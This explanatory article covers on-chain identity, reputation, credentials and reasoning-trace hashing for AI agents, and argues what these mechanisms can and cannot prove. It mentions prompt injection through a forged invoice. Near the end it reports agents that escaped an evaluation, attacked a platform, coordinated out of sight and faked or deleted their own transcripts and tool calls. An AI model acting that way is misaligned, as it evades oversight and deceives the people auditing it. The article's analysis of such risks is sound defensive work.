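# Decentralised verification of AI agent reasoning and on-chain gating of agent actions: what it can and cannot guarantee

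## What these protocols claim to verify

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, accounts or contracts. Since 2025, researchers, standards authors and start-ups have proposed protocols that put evidence about such agents on a blockchain. This evidence can be a registered identity, a fingerprint of the text the model wrote before it acted, or a proof of which model ran. A program on the same blockchain then permits or refuses the agent's next action based on that evidence. The proposers promise considerably different guarantees, and some promise more than their protocols can deliver.

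### How an agent comes to act

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, define an agent as a pair: a core, which is the language model, and a set of tools that it may use. The core takes in a transcript *h*, meaning everything so far (the prompt with its instructions, incoming messages, results of earlier steps). It returns a text *y* together with a set of tool calls, each of which names a tool *t* and the input *x* for it:

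Core(*h*) = (*y*, {(*t*₁, *x*₁), (*t*₂, *x*₂), …})

An ordinary program around the model runs the tools, appends their results to the transcript and calls the model again. The model is probabilistic, so the same transcript can produce a different answer the next time.

The reasoning trace is the text a model writes before or while choosing an action, plus any recorded tool calls. The definition treats text and tool calls as two outputs of one function. Earlier text enters the transcript and can influence later calls, but the set-up does not guarantee that the written reasons produced the call.

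All of this runs on a computer, and whoever controls it (the host) can swap the model, tamper with the inputs, invent outputs or show only the convenient ones. Grigor and colleagues treat the host as the main adversary, citing cases in which developers posed as their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain.

### Ledgers, hashes, signatures and stakes

A blockchain, or ledger, is an append-only record that many computers, called nodes, keep in agreement. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of agents on blockchains, model it as a deterministic state machine. A function δ takes the current state *s* and a transaction *t* and gives the next state, or nothing at all if the transaction is invalid. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that every node runs identically, so its rules help to decide which transactions are valid. Xia and colleagues write the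 permission rule as a function *P*(*a*, *t*, *s*) of agent, transaction and state, and require that

*P*(*a*, *t*, *s*) = deny ⟹ δ(*s*, *t*) is undefined.

The requirement is that a refused transaction changes nothing, even when an agent strings together several transactions that the rule would allow individually. If a contract meets this requirement, the agent's operator cannot quietly overrule a refusal unless the contract gives someone that power.

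A hash is a short fingerprint of data of any length, 256 bits in the case of the common function SHA-256. Changing one comma in a text produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Publishing a hash is therefore a commitment to the data that doesn't reveal it. Anyone who later receives the text can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. If they match and the ledger dates the entry, the text existed in exactly this form by that date, but the match doesn't show whether the text is true or who wrote it. A bare hash also fails to hide text that is easy to guess. If the text is either "approve" or "refuse", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches, so careful designs hash the text together with a secret random value. Ledger space is expensive and public, so systems usually keep only hashes and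 status entries on the ledger and store the full material elsewhere, as the survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes.

A digital signature shows that a particular private key signed a specific sequence of bytes. Anyone can check this with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. The signature cannot show whether the agent, its operator, or a thief used the private key.

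Neither tool can verify a judgement, such as a validator's verdict that an agent did its work properly. (Here, a validator is a party that checks an agent's work, not a node that maintains the ledger.) Many protocols use financial incentives instead. The validator deposits a sum, called the stake, and loses some or all of it if the protocol finds that the validator cheated. This penalty is called slashing. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), for example, weights auditors' votes by stake and sets the payoffs so that honest auditing should earn money and malicious auditing should lose it. Slashing deters cheating only if someone can establish that it happened, and only if the expected loss exceeds what the validator could gain by cheating.

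### Why anyone wants this

These protocols seem unnecessary within one company, which runs the agents, keeps the logs and can switch everything off. Problems arise when agents with different owners deal with each other. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft Ethereum standard for registering agents, was proposed because the existing Agent-to-Agent protocol assumes trust between the agent that assigns a task and the agent that performs it. The standard is meant to let agents find and hire each other across organisations without such trust. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) gives the example of a cross-border merger in which agents from several firms summarise and redact documents. A redaction error exposes private data, and it is unclear whether the model's vendor, the local legal team or the party coordinating the agents is liable. Each may have logs, but on its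 own platform and under its own control.

Such logs are weak evidence in a dispute. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that in a compromised agent, the code that misbehaves also writes the trace, and that an operator with an incentive to falsify the trace can rewrite it before the agent's owner receives it.

The need for cryptographic proofs is narrower than the literature tends to suggest. o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, a blog post by a company building such proofs, names three conditions that should all hold before the cryptography is worth using: someone who distrusts the operator needs convincing, the inputs are too sensitive to publish, and agents delegate work to other agents. If only the operator needs convincing, ordinary logs are enough.

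### A request for 8,000 USDC

Suppose a fund holds 1,000,000 USDC (a digital token that its issuer redeems for US dollars) in a smart contract. The fund lets an agent pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to 10,000 USDC per payment. An invoice arrives, and the agent asks to pay a supplier 8,000 USDC.

In a typical protocol, the agent already has an entry in a public registry and a credential, which is a statement signed by the fund about what the agent may do. The agent reads the invoice, writes its reasoning trace and posts the hash of that trace on the ledger. The service that runs the model supplies evidence that a particular model produced this response from this prompt. In some designs, a panel of validators reads the trace and reports a verdict. The agent then sends a signed payment request, with the evidence attached, to the gate, which is the contract that holds the money. The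 contract checks the signature, the credential, the evidence, the amount and the payee. It transfers 8,000 USDC and logs the payment only if every check succeeds. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) describes a similar design that has no validator panel but uses a mandate that the user signs in advance for the specific purchase. The paper's security analysis is qualitative.

### Six questions that come apart

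The evidence in this story bears on six different questions:

1. Who is the agent?
2. Is the record unaltered?
3. Which model produced it, and from which input?
4. Is the written reasoning sound?
5. Did that reasoning drive the action?
6. Is the action within the set limits?

A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next, as the 8,000 USDC payment shows, but descriptions of these protocols often imply that it does.

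A valid signature from an agent's registered key identifies the agent, as far as a key can, but does not show how the request was produced. The operator may have replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one or typed the request by hand. IETF's *SPICE-INFERENCE-CHAIN* (2026), a work-in-progress draft for internet standards, calls this gap "computational spoofing": one can prove who delegated a task and what came out of it without proving that the claimed computation took place. Ordinary customers of AI companies have the same problem. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* observes that someone who calls a model over the internet can compare outputs but cannot verify that the promised model produced them.

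If an agent's reasoning trace exactly matches a hash posted before a payment, the text existed before the hash was posted and has not been changed since. This is useful against explanations invented afterwards. But the trace may still be made up, either by the operator or by a model that had nothing to do with the payment, so the match is not evidence about anyone's thinking. Mereum nevertheless claims that *SOLPRISM*, a hackathon project that records such hashes, proves "what the agent was thinking".

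Even with a valid proof that the right model ran on the prompt it received, the fund pays 8,000 USDC to a fraudster if the invoice in that prompt is forged. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) makes the same point about agents in a chain. Re-running one agent's model can show that it faithfully processed what the previous agent passed on, but if the previous agent was compromised, the input remains unverifiable.

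Unsound reasoning can still produce a correct result. Huang and colleagues construct a medical case in which two traces compute the same correct stroke-risk score of 2 for a patient. One trace applies the scoring rules properly. The other confuses the patient's age with his weight and a blood value, skips a rule and infers high blood pressure from the wrong evidence, but the errors happen to cancel. An agent can likewise pay a bill that is due after comparing the wrong two numbers. More worryingly, a trace can be sound line by line when something else caused the payment, such as an instruction hidden in the invoice that steered the model toward paying, with plausible reasons written alongside. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a trace reflects what caused the action. The developer rob-9 is more careful than most here. In *proof of thought*, rob-9 disclaims any proof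 that the reasoning was correct and claims, among other things, that it was coherent with the action. But a trace written to justify a payment would also be coherent with it, so coherence doesn't show that the reasoning caused the payment.

The payment of 8,000 USDC passes the limits because it is below 10,000 and the supplier is on the list. It would pass whichever model ran and whether the trace was honest or invented. Acharya acknowledges that an agent could still act in undesirable ways within its permitted scope. The limits would also stop an honest agent running the declared model from paying a genuine bill of 12,000 USDC, however good its reasons.

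o1Labs draw a strong conclusion from this asymmetry. A judgement call, they argue, cannot be proved cryptographically, while it can be proved that an enforcement point checked each action against an approved policy. They sell the second thing, so some caution is in order, but the distinction seems right. Companies that offer to verify reasoning are offering something of a different kind. SKALE Network's *ThoughtProof Launches on SKALE Bringing Independent Verification Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2026) advertises 97–98% accuracy on adversarial tests for a pair of checking services, and even if that vendor's figure holds up, it is an error rate on a test set, not a proof about the next payment.

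Standards often claim less than the marketing for products built on them. *Composition Note*, by Wu, Zwicker and Merlini, gives each layer of its proposed stack one thing to establish (who the agent is, what it committed and when, or which infrastructure processed the input) and lists what each layer leaves out. No layer covers soundness, causation or spending limits.

### Capability as permission, capability as skill

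The word "capability" can also cause confusion because these protocols use it in two senses. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a capability is a permission, held as a signed token that names the agent, the issuer, the service the agent may use, and constraints such as a budget and an expiry date. An agent can pass on part of its permission but cannot enlarge it. In the paper's example, a user gives a travel agent a budget of 5,000 dollars, and that agent gives a flight-booking agent 1,500 of it. *TessIndex* (2026) uses "capability" to mean a skill. Its protocol gives a new agent an example task, checks the proofs the agent produces along the way, and records a "Verified" status on the ledger.

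Verifying that an agent can handle invoices does not authorise it to move the fund's money. An agent with a valid token can spend up to the token's limit even if it is incompetent. Skills are also easy to advertise, and CryptoSlate reports that the ERC-8004 specification warns that advertised capabilities "might be non-functional or malicious". From here on, "capability" means permission, and a "gate" is the check that must succeed before an agent can use that permission.

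The two senses overlap when a protocol grants permissions based on tests. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes an off-chain gate that requires human approval before every irreversible action under an unverified skill (here, a package of instructions that the agent loads). Verification removes this requirement, but only for the actions it covered.

### Why the contract depends on outside evidence

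Two obstacles keep a contract from running the model itself, which would be the simplest approach. First, every node must get exactly the same result from the same transaction, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, and even without that randomness different hardware can round numbers differently. Second, the computation would cost too much. Ethereum meters computation in units called gas. An ordinary transfer costs 21,000 gas, a multiplication 5 and an addition 3. A model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. A direct implementation would therefore use about 104 billion gas per token, as much as five million transfers, not counting the gas needed to store the model.

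So the model runs elsewhere and the contract checks a substitute. The draft standard *ERC-8274* counts five kinds of substitute already in use, and each one moves the trust somewhere else:

| Evidence | What the contract checks | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof that the computation was correct | The cryptography and its implementation |
| Optimistic verification | That nobody successfully challenged the result in time | At least one honest, attentive challenger |
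| Secure hardware | A signed statement about the code that ran | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack |
| Oracle (a service that reports outside data to contracts) | The service's report | The service's operators |
| Group of signers, with or without stakes | Enough signatures | That enough of the signers are honest |

A contract's verdict is only as reliable as the source of its evidence, as *OnlyAgent*, another hackathon project, shows. Its gate requires a registered agent and a signature, at most two minutes old, from a trusted secure enclave (a hardware-protected area of a processor). The signature covers hashes of the prompt and the response, the addresses of the agent and the contract, the time and the blockchain. The documentation summarises the rule as "No proof, no access", but it also states that the deployed version uses a mock signer, so a request can pass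 every check without any enclave having run. The signed fields also include neither an amount nor a payee. If the fund used this gate with a real enclave and no further checks, the attested response could recommend paying 8,000 USDC while the transaction paid a different amount.

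## Agent identities, credentials and reputation on a ledger

A gate that admits only registered agents is only as selective as the registration process, and under the draft standard ERC-8004, registration takes one transaction and involves no examination. The standard defines separate registries for identities, customers' feedback and validators' verdicts. Each registry is a smart contract, with one copy per blockchain. Older copies of the specification, which still circulate, differ from the deployed contracts on who may leave feedback.

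### An identity that its owner can sell

To register an agent, its owner calls `register` on the Identity Registry contract. The contract creates a token under ERC-721, Ethereum's standard for unique tokens (NFTs), and gives it the next free number. The agent's identifier consists of that number, the registry's address and the blockchain, so agent 4,205 on one blockchain is a different entry from agent 4,205 on another. Whoever holds the token owns the entry, can appoint operators to manage it, and can sell the token like any other NFT.

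The token contains little more than a pointer to a registration file stored elsewhere. The file gives the agent's name, a description, an image, and a list of services, which are the addresses where the agent takes requests. It can also list the agent's entries on other blockchains and the kinds of evidence it supports, such as reputation or enclave attestations. The owner can replace the pointer with `setAgentURI`, and the ledger records the change. But if the pointer is an ordinary web address, whoever runs that website can rewrite the file without leaving a trace on the ledger. Pointers to IPFS, a storage network that derives a file's address from its hash, avoid this problem.

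The registry has stricter rules for the agent's payment address than for other fields. The address starts out as the owner's, and the contract accepts a different one only with a signature from the new wallet. De Rossi and colleagues explain in the contract documentation that a sale clears this field, so the buyer has to prove control of a wallet to set it again.

All this establishes only that somebody controls the key to an entry. The owner writes the description, and nobody checks it. The standard, published in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals series, acknowledges that it "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". It leaves checking those capabilities to the other two registries.

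### Feedback and verdicts

A customer rates an agent by calling `giveFeedback` on the Reputation Registry. The rating is a signed integer with a chosen number of decimals, so 9977 with two decimals means 99.77. The customer can add two free-form tags to describe what the number measures, and a link to a longer file, along with its hash. `revokeFeedback` marks a rating as withdrawn but doesn't delete it, and anyone can attach a reply with `appendResponse`. `getSummary` returns the average over a list of reviewers that the caller has to supply, and the contract computes no official score.

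Anyone except an agent's owner and operators may rate it. In the first version, from August 2025, De Rossi and colleagues required an agent to authorise a client before that client could leave feedback, and in a later draft the contract checked a signature as proof of authorisation. The deployed contracts no longer require authorisation. The old rule let agents block feedback from customers they expected to be unhappy, and it did not stop an operator from authorising his own second wallet. But it did prevent strangers from leaving bad ratings, which they can now do.

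The Validation Registry is for work that needs more than customers' opinions. The agent's owner or operator calls `validationRequest`, which names a validator and points to the inputs and outputs to be checked. Only that validator can answer, through `validationResponse`, with a number from 0 (failed) to 100 (passed). The validator can attach evidence and can answer again later, for example to change the verdict. The number doesn't show whether the validator re-ran the model, checked a zero-knowledge proof, read an enclave's attestation or checked nothing.

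Since the agent's side picks the validator, a score of 100 may come from a service that the operator has just set up. A gate that relies on this registry needs its own list of acceptable validators. The standard also leaves penalties for false verdicts to each validator's protocol.

For now the question is mostly theoretical, because the official contracts on live networks don't include a Validation Registry. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide published by the infrastructure company Alchemy on 9 September, reports that the registry went back for rework with specialists in secure enclaves. Earlier records are consistent with this. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the registry only on test networks. *0G Now Supports ERC-8004, the Trustless Agents Standard* (0G Labs, 2026) reports that when the official contracts repository added the 0G blockchain in June,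 it included only the other two registries. Other companies offer substitutes. Nillion (2026), for instance, advertises a validation layer for ERC-8004 agents on its own network. A gate that uses such a service depends on that company's arrangements, which the standard doesn't govern.

### What the registries contained in May 2026

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the registries' launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May. BSC and Base run the same kind of contracts as Ethereum at lower cost. The researchers also collected the files that the entries pointed to and records of payments through x402, a protocol agents use to pay for services over the web.

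| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

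The second row shows why registration totals alone are weak evidence of an agent economy. The paper's abstract describes the agents in that row as having a live endpoint, but the classification counts services that a file *declares*. An address in a file may lead nowhere, so the share of working agents could be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no file pointer, as did 37% on Base. Most BSC agents have a valid file, but two description templates account for 85.2% of the BSC agents that have a usable description.

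Bulk registration isn't always a sign of deception. A platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, apparently as a service to its users.

The ratings have no fixed unit, which is a more basic problem than fraud. Under the tag `review` on Ethereum, some customers rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a 4 can be excellent or dreadful. Other users record an agent's revenue in dollars in the same field. The average of these numbers is meaningless, even if every reviewer is honest.

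It is also easy to move. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, and an attacker wants the mean to be τ. One further rating *v* gives a new mean of (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to τ and solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero, and the contract accepts values as low as −10³⁸.

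An obvious repair is to cap ratings at 100. An attacker then needs several top ratings instead of one absurd one. To lift the mean to τ takes

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ)

of them, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four perfect scores to reach 90, which on Base would cost about one cent. For the median agent, Xiong and colleagues found, one is enough, and this is where the costs in the last row of the table come from.

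They compare the cost on Base with the money at stake and find that the median agent had received 259 times that cost in payments. Those payments totalled only 70 cents, so few people would bother to defraud the agent's customers. People would have a reason to do so if a fund used such a score to decide where to send 8,000 USDC.

### Who the flagged reviewers are

A new wallet can't pay for a transaction until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, and followed chains in which one reviewer funded the next. They clustered reviewers whose funding led back to the same source and flagged them as Sybils, meaning accounts that one party uses to pose as many.

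The percentages are neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of fakes, because checking for shared funders can both flag honest reviewers and miss fake ones. Unrelated customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange often receive their first funds from the same withdrawal wallet. The researchers discard funders that are smart contracts, but this would not remove exchange wallets, which are usually ordinary accounts. An app that pays its users' first transaction fees, or an employer that funds its staff's wallets, could also make unrelated or honest reviewers look like one person. A careful attacker can avoid detection by funding each wallet through a separate route.

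Other observations make coordination likely in the largest clusters, whose members rate long lists of agents with the same few scores and tag templates. Their purpose is less clear. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 on BSC, and hardly changed it on Base. Some of these clusters may be automated rating services rather than people buying praise, but either would mislead a user who counts each wallet as an independent opinion.

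Even without the clustering, there is reason to doubt the raw scores, because most ratings come without any sign that the reviewer was a customer. Between 98.7% and 100% of feedback records, depending on the blockchain, contain neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a USDC transfer of the type that x402 uses.

### Making fake reputation expensive

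`getSummary` requires a list of reviewers because an unfiltered average invites Sybil attacks, and the standard anticipates that services will emerge to rate the reviewers. Filtering works well for a fund that knows ten reputable firms and counts only their ratings. But the fund then relies on those firms, and an agent that none of them has hired has no score, even though the registry was built for dealing with strangers.

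Filtering reviews by proof of payment is better than not filtering them. A feedback file can include the x402 transaction that paid for the job, and Singh recommends counting only reviews that come from known clients or include such a receipt. The receipt shows only that money moved between two wallets. If the operator owns both, the review costs him little more than the transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute, or giving reviews more weight as the volume of payments grows. A deposit works only if someone can establish that a review was false, and an operator can inflate payment volume by moving the same money between his own wallets.

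They also recommend medians instead of means. An attacker can move a median to an arbitrary value only by controlling about half the ratings, for example by adding five fake ratings to four honest ones. That is a serious obstacle if each rating requires a real person, but not if a rating costs a quarter of a cent.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money a false reputation can put at risk. Each agent trusts particular other agents up to a stated amount, which sets the capacity of a one-way link between them. A smart contract admits a payment only if the network's links from payer to payee have enough free capacity to cover it, and it reserves that capacity until the payer reports on the job. Good or neutral feedback frees the capacity, while bad feedback removes it permanently.

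In their example, A and C are honest and B is an attacker. Only two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from the honest agents into B's part of the network. B creates four false identities and gives them links of 1,000 to each other. Any payment from an honest agent to one of these identities still has to cross one of the two original links, so honest agents can have at most 10 + 10 = 20 at risk at any time, however many false identities B creates.

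An attacker can also pose as a customer, hire honest agents and leave bad feedback to use up their capacity. The protocol limits this too. The attacker must first pay honest agents to gain any capacity towards them, and if a route may have at most *H* links, each unit of that capacity can destroy at most *H* − 1 units between honest agents. In the paper's tests with up to 10,000 false identities, exposure stayed within the proven bound. It cost between 4 and 21 US cents to admit a common payment.

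Zhang and colleagues seed the network with links from a set of agents, called TrustRoots, that they assume are honest. Somebody has to choose these agents, and if one of them is dishonest, the argument starts from a false premise. A new provider can get its first link by paying a TrustRoot a fee, so an attacker can buy links too, and these add to the bound. The bound also limits only money and doesn't measure merit. A fraudster whom honest agents trust up to 8,000 USDC can receive the fund's 8,000 USDC, but an honest new supplier with no links can't.

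### Credentials from a known issuer

Reputation collects the opinions of many people, who may be strangers, while a credential is a statement from one party whom the person relying on it has decided to believe. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised a format for each of the two parts that a credential system needs.

A decentralised identifier (DID) names a subject and leads to a small document listing public keys and, optionally, service addresses. Whoever controls the DID can replace a key without changing the name. No central authority issues DIDs, which makes them convenient and also lets one person create a thousand of them. An ERC-8004 registration file can list a DID among its services.

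A verifiable credential is then a set of claims about a subject, signed by an issuer. Suppose an auditing firm tests the fund's agent and signs the claim "this agent passed our invoice test on 1 March". When the agent presents the credential, the gate, or a service that works for it, checks four things:

- The issuer's signature matches the claims.
- The issuer is on the list of those the fund accepts.
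- The credential has neither expired nor been revoked.
- The agent can sign a fresh random message with the key that belongs to its DID, so that a thief with a mere copy of the credential fails.

The second check matters most, and cryptography does not help with it. Anyone can create a DID, call it an auditing firm and sign flattering statements about their own agent, and all the signatures will be valid. The fund has to decide which issuers to trust, just as AgentValve needs its TrustRoots.

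Revocation is harder on a ledger than on the web. Issuers commonly publish a long list of bits, one for each credential, where a 1 means revoked. A website can download this list before each decision, but a smart contract can't fetch web pages, so the issuer has to post the status on the ledger or another service has to relay it. A simple alternative is to give credentials short expiry dates. If a credential lasts one day, the gate never relies on one more than a day old, though this helps only if the issuer rechecks the agent before each renewal.

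### A risk score that never looks at the model

*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a standard with Ethereum's "Final" status, shows what an issuer might certify. It defines five checks on agents registered under ERC-8004, in which a provider examines the agent's token contract, image, contract code, website and wallet. The website, for example, must respond over an encrypted connection with a valid certificate. The wallet must have a transaction history, and the provider compares it with databases of known threats. Each check gives a risk score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and the overall score is the mean across the checks that apply.

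None of the five checks runs the model or examines its decisions. If its website and contracts are in order, an agent could earn a perfect score even if it pays every forged invoice it receives.

Averaging the scores can also hide a serious risk. If four checks return 0 and the wallet check returns 95 because the wallet appears in a database of thieves, the mean is 19. The standard labels any score up to 20 "Low Risk". A gate should use the highest of the five scores as well as the mean.

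The two standards also use opposite scales. Providers may post ERC-8126's risk score to ERC-8004's Validation Registry, where 100 means *passed*. In ERC-8126, 100 is the worst possible score, and the standard specifies no conversion. A contract that treats a higher score as better for every entry in that registry would rank the riskiest agents highest.

The reference code that accompanies ERC-8126 consists of placeholders that a real provider would have to replace. Its check functions return fixed scores of 25, 30, 30, 15 and 20, so every agent gets an overall score of 24, and what the code calls a proof is a plain hash of the result and the time. Even a genuine zero-knowledge proof would only show that the provider ran its procedure on some data. Cronian and Johnson themselves warn that providers could collude with malicious agents, and that passing the checks once doesn't guarantee future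 behaviour.

### How a true credential becomes false

That last warning applies to every agent credential. Suppose the auditing firm tests the fund's agent on 1 March and signs a credential valid for one year. In April the operator adds an instruction to the agent's prompt to pay urgent invoices first. In May the model's supplier replaces it with a newer version under the same name. In June the operator sells the agent's token to a stranger. In July the signature is still valid, and the statement it covers is still true, since the agent did pass on 1 March. But the model, the prompt and the owner have changed, so the test is weak evidence of how the agent that now asks for 8,000 USDC will behave.

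The ledger shows only one of these changes, the sale of the token, which leaves a transfer record. A gate can compare the present owner with the owner at the time of the test. This check is easy and worth making because under ERC-8004 the feedback stays with the token when it changes hands, so a buyer can acquire a good history that someone else earned. The check fails if the seller hands over the private key, or the whole company that holds it, because the ledger then records no transfer.

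The gate can't detect changes to an agent's prompt or model unless the credential identifies the prompt and model it covers. The issuer could include hashes of the prompt, the model's weights and the list of tools, and the gate could reject the credential when any of them differs. This would be an improvement, but it has two drawbacks. First, the gate would need evidence of which model and prompt produced the present request, which an identity registry doesn't supply. Second, every harmless correction to the prompt would void the credential and require a new test. Operators would therefore be tempted to ask for looser wording, and issuers who want their business might well agree.

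### What a thousand clean tests establish

Suppose nothing has changed since the test. How much does a clean result tell the fund? Let *p* be the unknown probability that the agent mishandles an invoice, and suppose that the auditing firm tries *n* invoices, drawn independently from the kind the agent will meet. The probability that the agent makes no mistake in any of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The firm now looks for the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, and takes "reasonably" to mean a probability of at least 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

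*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all the trials. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% probability of being safe.

Even with a bound of 0.3% from 1,000 tests without an error, an agent that handles 1,000 invoices a month could still get three wrong, for a total of 24,000 USDC at 8,000 USDC each. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the firm would need 300,000 trials without an error. A single error among the original 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

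The independence assumption is easy to violate. If the firm writes 50 invoices and makes 20 slight variations of each, an agent that can read one variation can probably read the other 19. The firm has then effectively run closer to 50 trials than 1,000, so the bound is nearer to 6%.

Identities that are easy to create also undermine the calculation. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.3% passes the test about once in 20 attempts. If an operator enters the same agent under 20 names, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the operator will show customers only that one. The issuer needs to know how many attempts the same operator has made, but can't learn this from a registry open to anyone.

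A fund's most important assumption is that future invoices will resemble the tested ones. This may hold for ordinary suppliers, but a fraudster tries different wordings until one works and then sends that one. An agent that passed 1,000 ordinary tests may fail on it every time.

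## Recording an agent's reasoning on a ledger

If an agent that passed its tests pays a forged invoice, the fund will want to know what the agent read and wrote before it paid. The operator can provide a log, but may have edited it since. A cryptographic hash of the log, posted on a ledger at the time of the payment, would expose any later edit. This technique is older than blockchains and works well, but it proves less about an agent than its promoters tend to suggest.

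### From a trace to 32 bytes

The operator first has to turn the trace into a fixed sequence of bytes, a step called canonicalisation. Listing the payee before the amount in a payment record, rather than after it, changes the hash but not the meaning. Everyone who checks the record therefore needs the same rules for field order, character encoding, dates and attachments. lambdasistemi's *On chain root anchoring*, the documentation for a small project, requires the format to be settled before anything is posted, because otherwise a hash on the ledger shows only that someone published some bytes.

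Posting every entry separately would be slow and expensive, so operators usually combine many hashes into one with a Merkle tree. Suppose the log of the 8,000 USDC payment has four entries:

- *e*₁, the invoice as the agent received it
- *e*₂, the reasoning trace
- *e*₃, the payment request
- *e*₄, the contract's reply

Let H be the hash function, and let ‖ mean joining two hashes end to end. The operator hashes each entry and then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left:

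*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*e*₂), *h*₃ = H(*e*₃), *h*₄ = H(*e*₄)

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

*R* = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

He posts only the last hash, the root *R*, and keeps the four entries in his own storage. With SHA-256, *R* is 32 bytes however long the log is.

Months later an auditor asks for the reasoning trace. The operator gives her *e*₂, *h*₁ and *h*₃₄. She hashes *e*₂ to get *h*₂, combines it with *h*₁ to get *h*₁₂, combines that with *h*₃₄, and compares the result with the *R* on the ledger. If they match, *e*₂ was in the tree. She sees only hashes of the other entries. If the operator had altered *e*₂, he could not in practice find other hashes that produce *R*. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

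ERC-8263, a draft Ethereum standard, defines a contract for posting such hashes. The caller supplies an identifier for the agent, such as its ERC-8004 number, and a 32-byte hash, which can be a Merkle root. The contract publishes both as an event, a notice kept on the ledger. TruthAnchor-AI's *ERC-8263* puts the cost at about 50,000 gas in the first version, a little more than two ordinary transfers. For a tree of 1,000 entries, this is about 50 gas per entry.

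The later version of the function doesn't take a signature from the agent. Wu and colleagues rely on the verifier's rules to establish whether the account that posted a hash may act for the agent. Without such rules, a stranger's hash could pass for the agent's. Wu and colleagues also note that anyone can check the posting through a public access point to the ledger. Companies often run these access points, so a careful auditor would query several of them or run her own node.

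### What a match establishes

*CIP 0190*, a standard for such records on the Cardano blockchain, states the claim as "this content existed on or before this block". The auditor also knows that her copy is identical to the one the operator hashed, but she can conclude nothing more from the match alone.

The block containing a root shows only the latest time at which the entries under that root could have been written. If the operator posts a root every hour, an entry under the 11:00 root may have been written a minute earlier or a year earlier. Positions in the tree don't show the order of events either, since the operator arranges them. Posting each entry separately is not much more reliable. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, notes that fees and network delays can change the order in which postings reach the ledger.

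A matching *e*₂ can still be fabricated, because any text can be hashed. For example, a compromised logging program may have replaced the real exchange with a harmless one before hashing it. Even if *e*₂ is genuine, the operator may have left out a fifth entry, such as a message instructing the agent to pay this supplier without asking questions. A Merkle proof shows that an entry is in the tree, but not that the tree contains everything that happened.

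The hash also does not preserve the text. If the operator loses or withholds *e*₂, the auditor cannot reconstruct it from the 32-byte hash. Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude data availability from their verification protocol. Storing the trace on IPFS does not solve the problem, because the file disappears once nobody keeps a copy. A better precaution is to give an encrypted copy to someone outside the operator's control before the payment goes out, and to make sure the auditor can obtain the key.

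These gaps would have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a security evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Brömme, an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Some tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their transcripts, and a few demonstrations of fake tool calls succeeded. Early hashing would have exposed later edits to entries in the official log. It would not have revealed messages that were never logged, and a fake tool call would still have had a valid hash.

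### A black box for agents

Brömme wrote his working paper, dated 3 September 2026, in response to this incident. It proposes an event recorder for agents, like an aircraft's black box. It describes a general architecture and contains no performance or security tests.

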